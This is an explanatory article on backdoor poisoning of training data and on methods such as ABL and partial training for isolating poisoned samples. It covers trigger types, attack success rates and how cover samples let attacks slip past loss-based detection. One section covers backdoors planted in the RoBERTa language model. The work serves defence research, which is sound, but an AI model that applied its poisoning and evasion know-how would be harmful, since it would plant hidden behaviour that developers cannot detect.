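# Isolating Backdoor-Poisoned Training Samples by Partial Training of a Neural Network

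## What is a backdoor in training data, and what can a defender observe?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that makes a machine-learning model give an output of an attacker's choosing whenever its input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally otherwise. An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the model by adding the trigger to a small share of its training data. Developers often train on third-party data in quantities too large to check by hand. One line of research therefore tries to find the altered samples by how a neural network learns them, and some methods deliberately weaken the network so that those samples stand out. *Partial train and isolate, mitigate backdoor attack* (Li and Gao, 2024) proposes one such method, partial training (PT), which freezes the first layers of a network, trains the rest, and picks out suspicious samples by their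 loss.

### How a classifier learns

Most of this research concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes; the class with the highest probability is its answer. In between, the network computes in layers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early demonstration of backdoor attacks, write a layer as

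aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where a₀ is the image, aᵢ is the output of layer i, and φ is a simple non-linear function. The weights wᵢ and biases bᵢ are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In image networks most layers are convolutional, which means that each output depends only on a small neighbourhood of the layer below. These layers extract features: their outputs indicate whether certain shapes are present. The last layers turn the features into class probabilities. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, cut the network at this joint into a feature extractor and a small classifier, though ordinary training adjusts both parts together.

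Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the network's prediction is from the label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for one sample is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the sample's label. If p is 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. If p is 0.1, as when the network gives ten classes equal probability, the loss is 2.3, and if p is 0.01, it is 4.6. Training updates the parameters after each small batch of data, and a full pass through the data is called an epoch. A sample's loss therefore depends on the model and the epoch as well as the sample.

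Freezing some layers means keeping their parameters fixed while training the others. Frozen layers still process every image and pass on their results.

### One poisoned data set

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, with 50,000 training images split evenly among ten classes. Suppose an attacker takes 250 images from each class, stamps a small black-and-white patch in the corner of each, and labels all 2,500 "bird". Li and Gao describe such a data set, and *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) uses the same patch and label as its illustration.

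The patch is the trigger and "bird" is the target class. The 2,500 patched images are the poisoned samples, and the other 47,500 are clean. The poisoning rate, the share of the training set that is poisoned, is 5 per cent. The label "bird" covers 7,250 images, of which 4,750 are clean birds, 250 are patched birds and 2,250 are patched pictures of other things, so about 34 per cent of the target class is poisoned. A network trained on this set learns to recognise birds and to classify patched images as birds.

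This is a dirty-label attack, because the attacker changes labels. A person who looks at a patched ship labelled "bird" will see the mistake. A clean-label attack avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels alone. In Li and Gao's clean-label version, the attacker poisons 2,500 of the 5,000 bird images, which is still 5 per cent of the training set but half of the class. Published poisoning rates can be shares of either the class or the whole set. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) state the rate of their clean-label attack as a share of the target class and all others as a share of the whole set.

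Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out. When Turner and colleagues stamped the patch on correctly labelled images and changed nothing else, the attack mostly failed. Even at 25 per cent poisoning, it succeeded more than half the time for only one class. The network can learn to classify a picture of a bird from the bird itself, so the patch adds little.

### The triggers that recur in tests

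Researchers test defences against a fairly stable set of attacks. BadNets, the patch attack in the example, replaces a few pixels with a small fixed pattern. Blend, described by Chen, Liu and colleagues in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), lays a second image faintly over the whole picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) notes that the overlay is still visible in a 20 per cent mix, the default in the test suite BackdoorBench.

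Two of the recurring attacks are clean-label. SIG, introduced in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019), adds faint regular stripes to images of the target class. It needs more poisoned images than a dirty-label attack. In the paper's tests on handwritten digits, the success rate fell quickly once fewer than a fifth of the target-class images carried the signal. The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, abbreviated CL or CLB, adds the corner patch to slightly distorted pictures that still look like birds. The patch may be fainter than in BadNets, or appear in all four corners.

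Other triggers have no fixed, visible pattern. WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image slightly and smoothly. People trying to tell altered images from unaltered ones misjudged 28 per cent of them with WaNet, compared with less than 8 per cent with each of four older triggers. The input-aware dynamic attack, or IAB (Nguyen and Tran, 2020, *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*), gives every image its own pattern, and a pattern made for one image generally doesn't work on another. The low-frequency attack (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021, *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*) uses a smooth, blurry pattern without the abrupt pixel-to-pixel changes that patches and overlays leave. Adaptive Blend (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022, *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*) puts only weakened pieces of the overlay in the training images.

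### What each side controls

Gu and colleagues considered a dishonest contractor who trains the model and hands it over. WaNet and IAB in their original form also assume control over training. Isolation methods address a weaker attacker, who can alter the data but not the network's architecture, the loss or the training schedule, and tests of these methods use WaNet and IAB only to poison the data. The weaker attacker is still dangerous. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker with no knowledge of the model or the rest of the training data, and adding about 50 poisoned images to some 600,000 gave a face-recognition system a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

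The defender has the training data and runs the training, so they can change the loss, freeze layers, stop early, or train a model only to study it and then discard it. But they do not know whether anyone has poisoned the data, how much of it is poisoned, or what the trigger is.

In isolation research, the defender often also has no verified clean set, a collection of images known to be free of tampering. By contrast, *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, describes access to such a set as a standard assumption. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) reject that assumption in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* because somebody would have to vet the images by hand. They also want a defence to preserve accuracy when the data are clean and to add little training time.

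An experiment by Turner and colleagues suggests how much a defender gives up by working without clean images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to compute the loss of 50,000 others, 100 of which were poisoned with wrong labels. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 poisoned ones, whereas a random draw of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. A model trained without the trigger classifies a ship with the trigger patch as a ship, so the label "bird" produces a high loss.

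Without a clean set, the defender has to train on the suspect data itself. The network then learns the trigger, usually sooner than it learns ordinary images, so a low loss rather than a high one can suggest that a sample is poisoned. The defender can record each sample's loss, predicted probabilities and layer outputs at every epoch, and has to infer from these whether the sample is poisoned.

Isolation works on the training data, unlike two other kinds of defence. Some defenders receive a finished model and inspect or repair it. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method of this kind, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign any image to a given class, and raises an alarm if one class needs a far smaller pattern than the others. Other defenders filter inputs after deployment. The STRIP method overlays other pictures on an incoming image and treats it as suspect if the prediction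 stays the same. Neither kind of defence needs the training data, which suits a customer who bought the model, but the backdoor is already in place. Isolation tries to keep it out of the final model, even if a preliminary model has to learn it first. Nearly 60 per cent of the defences surveyed by Abad and colleagues act after training, and about a third act during it.

### Measuring the model and the split

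Clean accuracy is the final model's accuracy on test images without a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues, like Li and Gao, leave out test images that already belong to the target class. For example, CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 of them birds. If the target class is "bird", the tester puts the patch on the other 9,000 images, and a model that classifies 8,910 of them as birds has an ASR of 99 per cent. If the birds were included, even a perfect model without a backdoor would have an ASR of 10 per cent, because it would classify them correctly.

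Isolation itself means splitting the training set into a suspected-poisoned part and a presumed-clean part. The isolation rate is the share that goes into the suspected part, and Li and Gao set it at one tenth. Suppose that some method, applied to the running example at this rate, produces the following split (the numbers are invented):

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected part | 2,400 | 2,600 | 5,000 |
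| Presumed-clean part | 100 | 44,900 | 45,000 |
| Whole training set | 2,500 | 47,500 | 50,000 |

Isolation precision is the share of isolated samples that are poisoned, here 2,400 of 5,000, or 48 per cent. Isolation recall is the share of poisoned samples that the method isolates, here 2,400 of 2,500, or 96 per cent. Precision could not have exceeded 50 per cent here, because the method isolated 5,000 images and only 2,500 were poisoned. In general, precision times isolation rate equals recall times poisoning rate, so a defender who does not know the poisoning rate cannot know the highest precision achievable.

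Even this high recall may be too low, because it leaves 100 poisoned images in the presumed-clean part, or 0.2 per cent of it. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) reports that several powerful attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples. If the attack is one of those, a model retrained on the presumed-clean part will have the backdoor again. Safety depends on the number of poisoned samples left behind, which can be high in a large training set even when recall is high.

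Mistakenly removing clean images lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on which images are lost. If the 2,600 lost images were spread evenly, each class would lose about 5 per cent, which would probably do little harm. If they were all birds, the class would lose more than half of its clean images. The second case is closer to what happens in practice. Zhao and Wressnegger found in 2025 that a model strongly attuned to the backdoor put most of the target class's clean images in the suspected part. Training on the remainder gave low accuracy until they added a step to recover those images. Their 2026 method no longer aims to keep every clean sample, as they argue that a smaller, informative selection can train an equally good model.

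The priorities change if the defender uses the suspected part for unlearning, which is further training that removes a learned behaviour. A small part that is almost purely poisoned may then be more useful than a large mixed one, even at low recall.

Li, Koren and colleagues also point to the case in which nobody has poisoned the data. A fixed isolation rate of 10% would still remove 5,000 images, all of them clean. Precision would be zero and recall undefined, but the defender would not know this, because only a researcher who planted the poison can fill in the table above.

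## Why are poisoned samples often learned first, and when does this fail?

The idea that a low loss can indicate that a sample is poisoned goes back to an experiment that Li and colleagues ran in 2021 for their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL). They poisoned 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 with one of nine attacks at a time, trained a small image network (WideResNet-16-1) on it in the ordinary way, and plotted the average loss of the poisoned and the clean samples over the first epochs. Six of the attacks were BadNets, Blend, SIG, the label-consistent attack (CL), the input-aware attack (which they call Dynamic) and Trojan, which uses a watermark-like pattern. The other three, feature collision (FC), DFST and the latent backdoor attack (LBA), target the features inside a network.

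For all nine attacks, the loss fell faster on the poisoned samples than on the clean ones. For six of them, the loss on the poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs. It fell more slowly for the other three, SIG, FC and LBA.

Li and colleagues regard the fast learning of poisoned samples as a weakness that attackers cannot easily avoid, because a trigger that a network learns slowly would either work less well or need more poisoned samples. Their results support this only in part. Raising the poisoning rate of BadNets from 1 to 5 to 10 per cent made the loss on poisoned samples fall faster, and FC, one of the attacks learned slowly, had the lowest success rate of the nine, at 89 per cent. But SIG and LBA were also learned slowly and both had success rates above 99 per cent, so an attacker can apparently slow the learning of a trigger somewhat while barely reducing the attack's success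 rate.

### Holding the loss at a threshold

Li and colleagues found that stopping after a few epochs and deleting the samples with the lowest loss is an ineffective defence. The curves show averages, and some poisoned samples still have a high loss when the average is near zero. Those samples would stay in the training set and could still plant the backdoor. Waiting longer doesn't help, because after about 20 epochs many clean samples have a low loss too. When the researchers trained on BadNets data for 20 epochs and took the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss, only 26 per cent of these were poisoned, compared with the 10 per cent expected from a random draw.

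ABL therefore changes the loss so that clean samples have difficulty reaching very low values. For the first 20 epochs, training minimises

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss of a sample and γ is a threshold. The sign is +1 if the loss is above the threshold and −1 if it is below. Above the threshold, training proceeds as usual. Below it, the update raises the sample's loss instead of lowering it, which Li and colleagues call local gradient ascent. They set γ to 0.5, the loss of a sample whose label has a probability of about 0.61.

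On its face, this rule should bring every sample to a loss of about 0.5, poisoned or not. Li and colleagues explain that poisoned samples escape because their loss drops so quickly. The shape of the cross-entropy loss suggests how this could happen. The push that a sample exerts on the network's raw score for its label has the strength 1 − p, where p is the probability of that label, and this is true in both directions. Here are three images from the running example, with invented probabilities:

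| Image | p | Loss | Direction of the push on the loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean bird, hard to recognise | 0.10 | 2.30 | down | 0.90 |
| Clean bird, partly learned | 0.65 | 0.43 | up | 0.35 |
| Patched ship labelled "bird" | 0.99 | 0.01 | up | 0.01 |

The hard bird gets ordinary training. The partly learned bird's loss has just fallen below the threshold, so training pushes it firmly back up. The model's confidence on the patched ship may have risen from 0.1 to 0.99 within a few updates, and the loss is nearly flat at that level, so training raises it almost not at all. Clean samples therefore tend to stay near or above the threshold, and samples far below it are mostly poisoned.

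At the end of this stage, ABL isolates the 1 per cent of samples with the lowest loss. Against BadNets, the precision of this step rose to 100 per cent on three datasets, from 26 per cent on CIFAR-10, 21 per cent on a 12-class subset of ImageNet photographs, and 89 per cent on GTSRB traffic signs. Thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 all gave the same precision. A higher threshold widened the gap between the average losses but made training less stable, and too high a threshold would keep the network from learning the clean task.

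On CIFAR-10, ABL isolated 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images with perfect precision, a recall of 10 per cent. This low recall is acceptable because ABL needs the isolated images only for a later unlearning stage.

Blend was harder to defend against than BadNets. After the complete method was applied, Blend still succeeded on 16 per cent of the triggered CIFAR-10 images and 25 per cent of the triggered traffic signs. Li and colleagues suspect this is because Blend's faint overlay mixes with the background and resembles patterns in clean images.

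The exact loss formula seems to matter less than the threshold. Flooding, an older technique for reducing overfitting, minimises |ℓ − b| + b, where b is the threshold, like γ in ABL. Its gradient for a single sample is the same as ABL's, and it worked about as well against four attacks. Label smoothing, which reduces overconfidence by softening the labels, worked much worse, perhaps because it made predictions similarly confident for clean and poisoned samples.

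### Why a trigger is easy to learn

In the running example, 2,500 images carry the same patch and the same label. Whenever one appears in a batch, the update strengthens the same connection between a few corner pixels and the label "bird". The 4,750 clean birds differ in pose, colour and background, so their updates are less consistent. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) measured this in a network with an added shortcut branch, where the consistent gradients of poisoned samples soon dominated.

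Shortcut learning occurs when a network relies on an easy cue instead of the features that define the class. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes it as the usual explanation for why backdoors work so well. According to the same paper, this explanation has led people to expect poisoned samples to form a separate cluster inside the network, and Qi and colleagues designed their adaptive attacks as counterexamples.

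Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, analyse a model small enough to solve exactly. Their data consist of two classes, each a cloud of normally distributed points around its own centre. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts each point by a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives it the label of the other class. The shift is the trigger, and α is its strength. The model is a single neuron,

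f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c

and the sign of f(x) is the predicted class. The first term and the constant c form an ordinary linear classifier. The second term measures how far x extends in a direction u, squares the result and multiplies it by a weight β/2. This is the model's only non-linear feature.

Seddik and Seddik compare a version without the feature (β = 0) with a version in which u points in the direction that responds most to the trigger. Freezing u in a random direction gives nearly the same model as leaving the feature out, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any given trigger, so the feature hardly responds to it.

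When u does respond to the trigger, poisoned data make β negative and turn the feature into a trigger detector. Both β and the squared term grow with α², so for small amounts of poison the trigger's effect on the output grows with πα⁴. The linear classifier also learns the trigger, but there the effect grows only with πα². To reach a given success rate with very little poison, the attacker has to keep these products constant, so the necessary trigger strength is proportional to π^(−1/2) for the linear classifier and π^(−1/4) for the model with a learned feature. With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be ten times as strong against the linear classifier, but only about three times as strong against the model with a learned feature.

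On data modelled on handwritten 3s and 8s, with α = 1 and 1 per cent of one class poisoned, the attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time with the learned feature and 15 per cent without it. Attacks on ordinary neural networks also worked with a weaker trigger when the networks could learn features than when their features were frozen.

This analysis describes the model at the end of training, so it supports the finding about early epochs only indirectly. It also sets u to its ideal direction from the start. When Seddik and Seddik let gradient descent find the direction, its overlap with the trigger reached between 60 and 95 per cent of the maximum. The clean task in their model needs no learned features, because a linear classifier separates the two clouds as well as any classifier can. Freezing the feature therefore hampers only the backdoor. In a photograph classifier, random frozen features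 would also make birds and ships harder to recognize, and the theory does not predict whether the backdoor or the clean task would suffer more.

### Detection needs an assumption about the trigger

If a trigger is just a feature that is easy for a network to use, a defender has to distinguish it from the easy features in clean data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that making this distinction is impossible in general. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. A classifier trained on these images tended to label other things as cats when they wore hats. Yet a cat in a hat is a plausible picture with a correct label, so it is not obvious that a defence should flag it.

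Backdoors can arise from ordinary training data without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and earlier researchers had found that antlers have a similar effect for the class "deer" in CIFAR-10. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must make assumptions about the data or the attack, whether or not its designers state them.

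Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. For any feature, let g(k) be the average output of a model on samples with that feature, where the output measures how clearly the model prefers the sample's label, and where exactly k training samples have the feature. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the gain from one more example. A backdoor that works must have a low g without any poisoned samples and a high g with all of them, so g has to rise steeply somewhere in between. And if a natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, it would itself make a better backdoor, and a defender would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

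To test the assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks per set-up, each on a random half of a poisoned CIFAR-10, and used them to estimate how strongly each sample depends on the trigger. In seven of eight set-ups, a randomly chosen poisoned sample ranked above a randomly chosen clean one by this estimate at least 97 per cent of the time. In the eighth, a dirty-label attack with 5 per cent poison, the figure was 61 per cent. Half of the poisoned samples were enough to establish that backdoor completely, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was zero. Training on random subsets of 30 per cent instead raised the figure to 99 per cent.

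Those tests used the true list of poisoned samples. A defender does not have that list and must search for the group with the greatest strength, which Khaddaj and colleagues could do only approximately. Their approximate search still worked well. In their first set-up, removing the highest-scoring tenth of the data and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images from 20 to 85 per cent, while clean accuracy fell by less than two points.

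ABL assumes that a network learns triggers faster than natural features, not that triggers are stronger. A defender therefore needs one training run instead of 100,000. But the general argument still applies, so ABL will raise false alarms on natural features that the network learns as fast as a trigger, and it will miss triggers that the network learns slowly.

### Spare capacity

Even a linear classifier can acquire a backdoor. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) shows how limited a model must be before it cannot, for problems with two classes. The paper calls inputs irrelevant if they practically never occur in clean data. It defines the memorization capacity of a learning problem as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a model of the given type could attach any labels while still classifying all ordinary data correctly. A backdoor attack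 exists if this capacity is at least one for the inputs that an attacker can produce with a trigger, and no attack can meet the paper's definition of success if it is zero.

Suppose one corner pixel is black (zero) in every clean image. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so this pixel's weight has no effect on clean images. If an attacker lights up the pixel in the poisoned images, training can give it whatever weight fits those images' labels. More generally, if the clean data occupy only s of the d available dimensions, a linear classifier has a memorization capacity of at least d − s. The capacity is zero if clean data fill a whole convex region and triggered inputs cannot leave it, because any change to the classifier's boundary would then misclassify some clean data.

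Manoj and Blum also show that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs depends on the complexity of the model, not on the amount of clean data, so the poisoning rate can be tiny in a large data set. They prove that filtering out enough poisoned samples and learning a backdoor-free classifier are nearly equivalent problems, provided the learner knows what kinds of alteration the attacker might make.

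The theory covers whether a model has the capacity to learn a backdoor, but not when during training it will learn one. It also assumes that the learner fits the entire training set, including the poisoned samples. A defender could fit the data less closely, hoping that the network would learn the task without learning the trigger.

### When the network learns the task first

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, observed the opposite order of learning from ABL. They took RoBERTa, a language model already trained on large amounts of general text, and trained it further on three classification tasks, including SST-2, where the model judges whether a film review is positive or negative. One attack inserted meaningless words such as "cf" and "mn" into the poisoned texts, and another altered their sentence structure.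 During training on SST-2 with inserted words, clean accuracy rose first and the attack success rate rose later. The researchers call the period in between moderate fitting, and their defence is to keep the model in that period.

Training for fewer epochs or with a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, often achieved this. In some cases neither was enough, and limiting what training could change worked better. Zhu and colleagues kept the pretrained model fixed and trained only a small set of added parameters. Common ways of doing this did not stop the backdoor by themselves, so the researchers computed all the added parameters from a short list of numbers, called a bottleneck, and reduced its length step by step from 256 to 1. In one test on film reviews with inserted trigger words, shortening the bottleneck from 32 to 4 cut the attack success rate from 97 to 8 per cent, while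 clean accuracy fell only from 94.5 to 93.7 per cent.

Their narrow bottleneck probably makes the trigger too slow to learn in the ten epochs allowed, much as a low learning rate would. They describe the bottleneck as reducing the model's capacity, but it does not do so in Manoj and Blum's sense. Training also adjusts the layer that expands the bottleneck into the full set of added parameters, so even a bottleneck of length 1 can in principle produce any values for those parameters, and the model still has room for the backdoor.

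Triggers that changed more of the text were harder to block. With a bottleneck of 1 on the film reviews, inserted words still worked in about 12 per cent of cases. An added sentence and an altered sentence structure each worked in 42 per cent, and rewriting the review in the style of the Bible worked in 61 per cent. Raising the poisoning rate from 10 to 20 per cent increased the success rate of the altered sentence structure from 42 to 66 per cent.

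A further experiment suggests that the model neglects the trigger because it is rare. Zhu and colleagues mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news articles that had their own labels and no triggers. As the bottleneck shrank from 32 to 1, accuracy fell from 95 to 92 per cent on the reviews, but from 95 to 71 per cent on the news articles.

The same researchers also trained VGG16, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, on a poisoned CIFAR-10, which allows a closer comparison with ABL. At a learning rate of 0.0005, the network mostly learned the ten classes in the first few epochs and the patch only afterwards. Zhu and colleagues noted the conflict with ABL and pointed to two differences: the network in the ABL experiment was not pretrained, and its learning rate was not low (it was 0.1, 200 times as high). A pretrained network can already extract useful features from photographs, so it may need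 only a small adjustment to tell birds from ships.

This explanation is plausible, but the image experiments did not include a network without pretraining, so they cannot show how much each difference contributes. The effect also did not extend to every trigger. Even with the same pretrained network and the same ten classes, fewer epochs and a lower learning rate did not prevent the network from learning the Blend trigger.

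Li and colleagues mentioned earlier work in which networks were more accurate on clean samples at the start of training, but objected that it covered only simple BadNets attacks. This objection does not resolve the conflict, because BadNets was one of the attacks their own network learned almost at once.

### Attacks that delay the trigger

An attacker can also deliberately slow down the learning of the trigger. In 2021, Li and colleagues considered this possibility but knew of no way to do it without interfering in the training itself. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) shows that altering the data is enough. In addition to patched ships labelled "bird", the attacker adds some patched ships labelled "ship", called cover samples. The patch then no longer guarantees the label "bird", so the network has to learn a more complicated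 rule.

When the training set included cover samples, the network in Guo and colleagues' experiment fitted the clean samples first, so a low loss no longer indicated poison. A smaller trigger or a lower poisoning rate can have the same effect, though the attacker may need several attempts to find a setting that works. All three measures also weaken the backdoor.

Guo and colleagues list ABL and four later defences that depend on early learning of the trigger and so share this weakness. Zhao and Wressnegger still rely on the premise of early learning when they train a reference model to recognise poisoned samples, on the grounds that a backdoored model is much easier to obtain than a clean one.

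### What decides the order

No single experiment has varied all of these conditions, but the results are consistent with a network first learning whatever requires the least change from its starting point. A network with random initial parameters needs many epochs to build features for ten kinds of object, but it can learn to detect a fixed patch in far fewer updates. A pretrained network already has most of the features for the clean task, so learning the patch may require the larger change. Blend and the rewritten texts alter the whole input, and existing features may already respond to them, which would explain why pretraining gave less protection there. Cover samples make the trigger itself harder to learn.

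Whether people can see a trigger seems to be a poor guide to how a network learns it. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) tracked the information in a network's internal representations during training and found different patterns for different attacks. By its measure, BadNets, which uses a visible trigger, blended into the model more smoothly than many attacks whose triggers people cannot see.

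If the rule is right, restricting a network will mainly hold back whatever it would have learned last. Without pretraining, that would usually be the clean task, so the trigger would stand out more. In a pretrained network, it would often be the trigger. The right degree of restriction also depends on the attack. In one of the tests on film reviews, a bottleneck of 4 nearly eliminated the attack that used inserted words, but the attack that used an added sentence still succeeded 98 per cent of the time at that setting.

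The order of learning determines how a defender should interpret the loss. If the network has learned the trigger first, the patched ship labelled "bird" has one of the lowest losses in the data set. If it has learned only the task, the same image has one of the highest, and isolating the lowest-loss samples will leave nearly all the poison in the presumed-clean part. In a clean-label attack, a network that has not learned the trigger treats a patched bird much like any other bird, so neither the lowest nor the highest losses identify the poison. The defender cannot tell which case applies by measuring the attack success rate, because that requires knowing the trigger.

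## How does partial training with frozen early layers isolate poisoned samples?

Partial training, like ABL, identifies poisoned samples by their low loss. ABL makes them easier to distinguish by putting a threshold in the loss function, whereas Li and Gao keep the ordinary loss and limit the network's ability to learn by freezing some of its layers. They regard a backdoor as overfitting to a trigger that either is a fixed pattern or follows a fixed rule. They expect freezing layers to make the network worse at ordinary images but have little effect on how well it learns the trigger. The loss would then rise mainly on clean samples, widening the gap between their losses and those of poisoned samples.

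### The four steps

The method uses two networks with the same architecture. Applied to the running example, it works as follows:

1. Train a base network on all 50,000 images in the ordinary way. It learns the ten classes and also the trigger.
2. Take a second network, freeze its first few layers, and train the rest on the same 50,000 images.
3. Compute the second network's loss on every training image and use it to pick out a tenth of them. These 5,000 images are the suspected part, and the other 45,000 are the presumed-clean part.
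4. Go back to the base network and train it for ten more epochs, lowering the loss on the presumed-clean part and raising it on the suspected part.

Li and Gao write the objective of the last step as

L = CE(D_c) − CE(D_s)

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, D_c is the presumed-clean part and D_s is the suspected part. ABL has the same objective in its unlearning stage. The learning rate is 0.001 for D_c and 0.0001 for D_s, so the steps that raise the loss are much smaller than those that lower it. The second network has no further use once it has scored the images. The defender deploys the repaired base network.

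Li and Gao used ResNet-50, a common image network with 50 layers of weights. Freezing the first tenth would fix five layers. Because early layers are small, these five contain about 100,000 of the network's 23.5 million parameters, or less than half a per cent. They still matter more than this share suggests, because everything the later layers receive has passed through them.

### A wider gap is not always a better split

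Isolation depends on the order of the losses, not on the distance between two averages. Here are five images with invented losses:

| Image | Loss, all layers trained | Loss, early layers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Clean car, very easy | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Patched ship labelled "bird", trigger well learned | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Patched ship labelled "bird", trigger poorly learned | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Clean bird, typical | 0.30 | 0.90 |
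| Clean bird, hard to recognise | 1.50 | 2.50 |

Freezing the early layers widens the gap between the average clean loss and the average poisoned loss from 0.40 to 0.83. But a defender who isolates the two images with the lowest loss gets the easy car and one patched ship from either network. Freezing helps only if the defender isolates three images, because the third would be the second patched ship with the frozen network but the typical bird with the fully trained one.

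Freezing therefore helps only if it moves clean images above poisoned ones in the ranking. The main obstacle is very easy clean images, because a partly frozen network is likely to classify them correctly too. Li and Gao's high isolation rate makes some sense for this reason, since isolating more images takes in the easy clean ones but also reaches the poisoned ones ranked behind them.

### Which is learned first?

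Li and Gao say they isolate samples by their loss, and their argument implies that the samples with the lowest losses are the suspicious ones. Yet they also report that a network generally learns clean features first and begins to overfit the trigger only after a certain epoch, and they give this as a reason to train for only five epochs. They do not make clear whether the five epochs apply to the base network, the second network or both.

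These two statements are hard to reconcile. If the second network has not learned the trigger after five epochs, selecting the samples with the lowest losses will miss the poisoned ones. The method works only if the second network has learned the trigger but does not yet fit much of the clean data.

The ABL experiments make this a reasonable expectation for a network that starts from random parameters, but there are exceptions. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, includes cases where samples poisoned with BadNets did not have lower loss than clean ones. Li and Gao describe an order that resembles what Zhu and colleagues found in pretrained models, so it matters whether their second network starts from random parameters.

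### Random or trained layers

Li and Gao say that they "initialize a model identical to" the base network before freezing its first layers. This could mean either a network with the same architecture and new random parameters or a copy of the base network, including the parameters it has just learned. These two versions would work quite differently.

If the frozen layers are random, the later layers have to learn from a scrambled version of the image. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured how much this reduces accuracy in an eight-layer network trained on ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell quickly when the first one or two layers consisted of random filters, and was close to chance when three or more did. They warned that other settings might give much better results, since the network with three random layers had failed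 to converge. Partial training needs this kind of damage to the clean task, but a network that has learned nothing would be useless.

ResNet-50 seems to work far better with random filters. *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) trained several standard networks on CIFAR-10 with their random filters frozen. ResNet-50 and a few similar architectures lost only 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy, while the others lost at least 16. The difference comes from pointwise convolutions, which ResNet-50 has throughout. These layers mix the outputs of different filters at the same position in the image. A weighted sum of the outputs of several fixed filters equals the output of one new filter, so training can build useful filters out of random ones by adjusting the weights.

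Li and Gao ran two of their four tests with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, so random early layers might have reduced performance on the clean task very little by the end of training. The reduction could still be larger in the first epochs, before the later layers have learned to compensate. Whether freezing has any visible effect may therefore depend on the length of training.

Partial training also requires the frozen random layers to respond to the trigger. In the model that Seddik and Seddik analysed, a frozen random feature hardly responded to it, but their model had only one such feature. The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 filters, and a black-and-white patch will change the output of many of them, so the later layers can probably learn to detect it. It is less certain that they can learn to detect a slight warp of the image, as in WaNet.

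Freezing early layers hardly reduces accuracy if they are copied from a trained network. Yosinski and colleagues kept the first layers of a trained network, froze them, gave the layers above new random parameters, and trained those on the same classes again. With one or two layers frozen, the new network was as accurate as the original. Freezing more layers did reduce accuracy, most clearly when the first four or five were frozen. They attributed the drop to neighbouring layers having adapted to each other during joint training in a way that the upper layers could not relearn alone. The first layer of almost any network trained on photographs detects edges and patches of colour, which are useful for most tasks, so there is little reason to expect that freezing it would reduce accuracy on the clean task.

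If "identical" is taken literally, the second network starts with all of the base network's parameters, not just the early ones. It would then have already learned both the classes and the trigger. Further training would mostly lower the losses that are still high, which belong to clean samples, so the gap between clean and poisoned samples would shrink. The base network's own losses, which require no further training, might then work at least as well as the second network's.

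A copy with new upper layers could still separate the samples after a few epochs, because those layers may learn the trigger before the clean task. A fully trainable network stopped at that point could do the same, so any separation Li and Gao obtained could come from short training rather than from freezing.

### The reported results

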